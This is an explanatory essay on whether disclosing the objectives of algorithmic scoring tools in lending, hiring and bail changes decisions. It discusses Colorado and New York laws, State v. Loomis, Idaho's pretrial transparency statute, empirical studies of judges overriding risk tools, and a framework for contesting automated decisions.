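Some states have tried to regulate automated decisions directly, and Colorado passed the most ambitious general law in 2024. It would have required organisations using high-risk systems to write impact assessments, available to the state's attorney general on request, stating each system's purpose and intended uses. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright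 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, covers technology that materially influences an important decision about a consumer. An adverse outcome includes a decision that denies, ends or materially restricts a consumer's access to something. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the organisation must then explain in plain language, within 30 days, what role the technology played. The consumer can also ask for the personal data the technology used, correct factual errors, and request a meaningful review by a person.

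A description of the technology's role need not include its objective. A lender could explain that a model scored the application and that low scores lead to refusal, without mentioning that the model predicts profit. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to write rules that clarify the duty, and could use them to ask for the target variable. The act makes an allowance for lenders that already send federal adverse action notices, so a refused borrower in Colorado may learn little more than one in another state. The rights to correct data and get human review could matter more to that borrower than the description.

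New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, looks more relevant to prices that depend on a borrower's mistakes. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display this notice beside it: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." An advantage over notices sent only after a refusal is that people who accept the price see it too. But customers can't tell from the notice whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price, or what the business was trying to maximise.

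The law also exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law that applies to almost every consumer lender, including non-banks. A New Yorker could therefore see the notice beside the price of a sofa but not beside the interest rate on the store card used to buy it.

### Secret scores and open records in criminal courts

American defendants have no general equivalent of the adverse action notice. The leading judgment on secret scores, *State v. Loomis*, is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision about sentencing, not bail. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

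Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score if its owner kept the method secret. The court rejected this because he could check the facts that went into the score, which came from public records and his own answers. It also relied on the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The court treated accuracy as a matter of correct inputs. But a defendant who confirms that he has two earlier convictions still can't tell how much they counted, or which outcome the developer designed the score to predict.

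The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat it as the deciding factor. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must warn judges about five things:

- the owner has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores describe groups of offenders and not particular individuals;
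- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population; and
- its developers made it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The last warning comes closest to stating the objective, because judges learn from it that the tool was built for a different decision. None of the five requires the owner to disclose what the tool was built to optimise. The warnings may also be of little practical use, because a judge who learns that the weights are secret still can't tell whether to trust the score less, or by how much. Justice Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The court had refused the owner's request to file a brief that might have helped.

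*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017. Such a challenge would be even harder to bring against a score used at a bail hearing, because the defendant may be free or convicted before a higher court considers it.

Idaho's legislature took the opposite approach to secrecy in 2019. Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code requires all pretrial risk assessment tools to be transparent and gives effect to this in three ways:

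1. Anyone may inspect, audit and test the documents, data and records that the builder used to make or validate the tool, as well as the written policies on its use.
2. If a court has considered a score, the parties to the case may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own result.
3. Neither the builder nor the user may rely on trade secrecy to withhold this material from a party to a criminal case.

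Idaho's statute applies to tools that estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or endanger the community, to recommend bail or conditions of release, including through a grid or schedule. It covers more than the list of records that Kleinberg and colleagues want organisations to keep, which ends with the training of the model. A defendant should be able to find the target variable in the builder's records and the release grid in the county's policies. Defendants, journalists and researchers don't have to sue first to see these documents.

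Idaho's law opens a tool's records to inspection but doesn't require anyone to state the tool's objective. A public defender with a hearing that afternoon doesn't have enough time or skill to work it out from data definitions, code and policy papers. The legislature also dropped an earlier version of the bill that required proof that a tool was free of bias, so an Idaho court can use a tool with a bad target as long as the records are open.

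Those records can show only the choices that somebody wrote down. If the local committee had filled in its grid without discussing how to weigh needless detentions against missed hearings, the file would contain no reasons to inspect.

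## Does disclosing an objective change what is decided?

Judges can depart from a county's release grid, so the county could publish every reason behind the grid and still jail different people from those it recommends detaining. Judges would then not be deciding cases by the objective the county disclosed. Disclosure could also fail if organisations ignore their duty to disclose or publish almost nothing.

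### A new default in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the version of the scoring system that took effect in March 2011 gave up to 24 points and sorted the totals into low (0–5), moderate (6–13) and high risk. A court officer phoned the judge with the risk level and the facts of the arrest, and the judge decided within minutes whether to require money bail. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could depart from that recommendation by saying a few words.

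Megan Stevenson, who later worked with Mayson on the survey comparing jail with crime, found that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020). More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), a network of liberal lawyers, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia meant to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison. The reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and some judges followed the recommendations far more closely than others.

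Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. When the law changed in June 2011, the formula stayed the same, and judges could already see the risk levels. Low- and moderate-risk cases gained a recommendation while high-risk cases did not, so Albright compared the two groups before and after the change. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases. Part of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to look. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases left a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions from the recommendation alone, for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

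That is a large effect for a change that gave judges no new information about the defendant, but they still often departed from the default. According to Albright's slides on the study, the law recommended no money bail in 90% of cases, while judges had previously chosen that option in 32%. A 50% rise from that base brings the figure to about half. The slides also report that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

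Albright's result is compatible with Stevenson's. A defendant who can afford bail is released either way, so a fall in money bail need not reduce the number of people in jail by much. Albright's data also end in 2013, before much of the gain had faded.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judge's liability. If a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever wrote the recommendation. A published default can therefore change decisions by protecting the judge, and a harsh default would likewise protect judges who jail people.

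### Whether judges improve on the algorithm

Judges' departures from the tool's recommendations would matter less if they corrected its mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether they did, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed hearings and one for new arrests. It recommends detention only when the new-arrest score is 6, whatever the other score. The city could truthfully say that its tool predicts both outcomes, although only the new-arrest score can lead to a recommendation to detain.

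The judges did respond to the tool, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation switched from release to detention. But they released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. These figures imply that judges jailed about 175 of every 1,000 defendants, including about 100 whom the tool had recommended releasing. Some of those 100 stayed in jail because they couldn't pay their bail, which the judge may not have intended. The tool's threshold therefore doesn't explain why most of the jailed defendants were there.

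A judge who prefers to jail fewer people will often overrule the tool without being worse at predicting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge jailed some of those people, so the researchers estimated how the group would have behaved from judges who released nearly all defendants with such scores, much as Arnold and colleagues did in New York. If the estimate is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%, the judge's departures from the algorithm raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

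The average addition was 2.4 points, which raised misconduct by about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random when to overrule it. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which police had arrested another released defendant for serious violence.

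The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they said they focused more on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic facts such as race.

These judges may have been pursuing an aim that wasn't built into the algorithm, though local law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar whether the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. A different balance between flight and danger therefore doesn't explain the judges' record. But the comparison, like the New York bail study, treats all detentions as equally harmful, so a judge who released a slightly riskier mother because she had small children at home would look unskilled.

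### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in about half of the cases, which the court chose by case number, and decided the rest without them. Imai and colleagues analysed the first 1,891 cases and found that the PSA made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. They also found weak signs that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky.

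Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to see whether the decisions had become more accurate. The PSA's recommendations didn't improve the judge's choices about cash bail, and following them automatically would generally have given worse results than leaving the judge to decide.

The two studies tested different parts of the objective, so this result does not necessarily contradict the findings from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the whole recommendation, including the cut-offs in the county's grid. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The tools and judges also differed between the two places, so neither result shows what would happen elsewhere.

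### How judges use a score

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. The judges used risk scores selectively. Several relied on them most when they had no time to read the file. One judge said she would disregard a high score for a 62-year-old charged with having 0.1 gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her detain a man despite his low score because he had used a high-capacity magazine.

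Hearings often began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. Judges who disagreed with a score usually said they were ruling "despite" it, then added a brief moral comment on the case. One judge admitted citing the score as a justification when a victim wanted the defendant locked up and the judge didn't. This is consistent with Albright's explanation, since citing the score let the judge deflect some of the blame.

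Esthappan's findings support Cofone and Strandburg's suspicion that officials concentrate on the mistakes people notice. Judges feared appearing in the news for a bad release but faced no political consequences for jailing someone with a low risk score. Interviews can't show how often this changed a decision, and the judges who agreed to talk may differ from those who didn't. But the interviews do suggest that Kentucky's gains faded because a bad release could still hurt judges politically after officials' early enthusiasm for the tool had gone.

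A tool's declared objective is only part of the court's objective. A county might declare that it treats one needless detention as equal to one missed hearing, while its judges act as though a missed hearing were far worse. A record of the judges' departures from the tool's recommendations would reveal the difference. The problem is smaller in lending, where the software often makes the final decision.

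### Requests and duties that produced little

Governments have often failed to explain their algorithms even when asked. Nicholas Diakopoulos of the University of Maryland worked with students who sent public records requests to all 50 states about algorithms in criminal justice. They asked for mathematical descriptions, data, validation studies, contracts and source code. Diakopoulos (2016) reports in *We need to know the algorithms the government uses to make important decisions about us* that nine states refused on the ground that a company owned the information. Kentucky cited its contract with a philanthropic foundation, but Oregon sent the variables and weights of a model for predicting reoffending.

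Brauneis and Goodman (2018), in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, describe 42 requests to public bodies in 23 states about six prediction programs. They wanted to learn what policy judgements the programs contained, and in almost every case they could not. Trade secrecy may not have been the main obstacle, because many agencies had few records to give. They concluded that governments would first have to create records of their objectives.

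New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it each year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice about the tool.

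Those counts don't prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has no such tool, or has concluded that its tool isn't covered. Employers with unflattering results also had a reason to conclude that their tools weren't covered, which may be why nearly all the published audits looked good.

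Enforcement was also weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Applicants seldom know that a tool scored them, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

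Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to disclose a hiring tool's objective. The published audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, but employers don't have to say whether it predicts good work, long service or willingness to accept low pay. Their response to the law is therefore evidence of whether organisations obey a duty to publish, and only indirect evidence of what declaring objectives would achieve.

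### Disclosures that changed a system

The hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined is the clearest case of a changed target. They took their findings about the score's cost target to the developer, which confirmed them in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a target that combined cost with health, which cut the excess of untreated illness among black patients by 84%. No law had required the disclosure, which happened because the researchers had unusual access to a hospital's records and the developer was willing to help.

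Idaho cut the care budgets of some disabled adults using a formula that it called a trade secret. After they sued, a federal judge ordered the state to disclose it. The plaintiffs' experts found that the formula's builders had thrown out a large share of their records because of errors and gaps. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the judge held that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated the right to due process.

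When the pandemic stopped school exams in England in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set A-level grades, which decide university places. On results day, it published a detailed technical report, which included the aim of keeping grades in line with earlier years. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of teachers' grades. Four days later, after protests, the government withdrew the algorithm and let students keep their teachers' grades. It's hard to know how much the report contributed to this reversal, because students could see the harm by comparing their two grades. But the report let critics show that the algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results, so a strong student at a weak school could lose out.

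The most relevant credit case concerns an input to a model. In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. Its model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Because of the settlement, no court tested this claim. Applicants could not have brought it themselves because they didn't know what was in the model.

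### Why an explanation may not be enough

A refused borrower who receives an explanation still needs grounds for getting the decision changed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision, where the borrower believes it was wrong, from "recourse", where the borrower accepts the refusal and asks what to do differently next time.

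They define what "wrong" means by the lender's own standards. Suppose the lender wants to approve people who will repay. Nobody can know this in advance, so the lender sets a threshold *τ* and should approve an applicant with facts *x* if the true chance of repayment, *p(x)*, is above it. In practice the lender has only an estimate from its model and the facts on file, written with marks above the letters because either may be wrong:

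$$\text{correct decision: approve if } p(x) > \tau \qquad\qquad \text{actual decision: approve if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

The usual explanations of an algorithm's decision don't show that the decision was wrong. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that he would have got the loan if his income had been $50 higher. He objects that he and someone earning $50 more should get the same answer. Even if he's right, it follows only that one of the two answers is wrong, and it could be the other person's approval. Other common methods have the same weakness. If an explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised his score, the model is probably inaccurate for someone like him, but his refusal may still be correct.

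Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse its decision:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose the lender could have chosen any of 100 models that it had no reason to rank, and 35 would approve the applicant while 65 would refuse. If approval is correct, 65 of the models are wrong about this applicant, and if refusal is correct, 35 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong.
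- **Errors in the file.** The applicant shows that a recorded debt belongs to somebody else and that the same model would approve the corrected file. This requires the lender to show applicants their data and let them test a few changes.
- **Relevant facts that the model never considered.** A borrower might produce a signed contract for a new job. The lender has no formula for this, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

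The first kind of evidence is the least decisive, since a 35% chance of error might justify a second look but would hardly justify automatic approval. All three kinds would cost lenders money, and letting applicants query a model could reveal how it works. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives Europeans rights to this evidence, though they present this as an interpretation of the law.

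Their framework takes the lender's aims as given, though they acknowledge that people may also have ethical reasons to contest a decision. It therefore doesn't cover people harmed by the objective itself. If a profit model refuses A because she never pays late, proving that she will repay doesn't help her, since the refusal is correct by the lender's standard. She can't choose the right evidence until she knows that the model predicts profit. Declaring the target is therefore necessary for contesting many decisions, but not sufficient.

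Defendants also need a chance to present their evidence before the judge decides. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges usually decided from the written risk report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. A defendant who had missed a court date because of a hospital stay could usually explain this only after the judge had decided.

### What separates the disclosures that worked

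The successful disclosures reached people who had something to compare them with. Obermeyer and colleagues had medical records, and the English students had their teachers' grades. A job applicant in New York who finds an audit summary has no comparable information about which candidates would have done the job well. A county that publishes its target and threshold should therefore also release outcomes and judges' decisions in a form that researchers can use.

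Somebody also had the power to change the system and something to put in its place. The federal judge could stop Idaho from using its formula, and British ministers could fall back on teachers' grades. The hospital score's developer made changes voluntarily, but a lender whose objective is profitable has much less reason to do so. A regulator that can open files without waiting for a complaint, as the Massachusetts attorney general could, is a better model for credit than New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144.

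An organisation shouldn't decide for itself whether the duty to disclose applies to it. A public register of every court and lender that uses a score would partly solve this problem, because anyone could then see that a missing declaration was a breach.

For bail, the duty to disclose also has to cover the judge. Kentucky asked judges for only a few words of explanation when they departed from the default. A court could require written reasons and publish each judge's departures, but it would need to count needless detentions as carefully as failed releases. Publishing only the crimes of released defendants would add to the pressure that already leads judges to jail people with low risk scores. The court could only estimate needless detentions, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

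These conditions come from a few prominent cases, and disclosures that brought down a tool get more attention than ones that nobody read. The Kentucky and Dane County studies used much better comparisons, but they tested the effect of giving judges a recommendation or a score. No study has compared courts or lenders that had to declare their objectives with similar ones that didn't.
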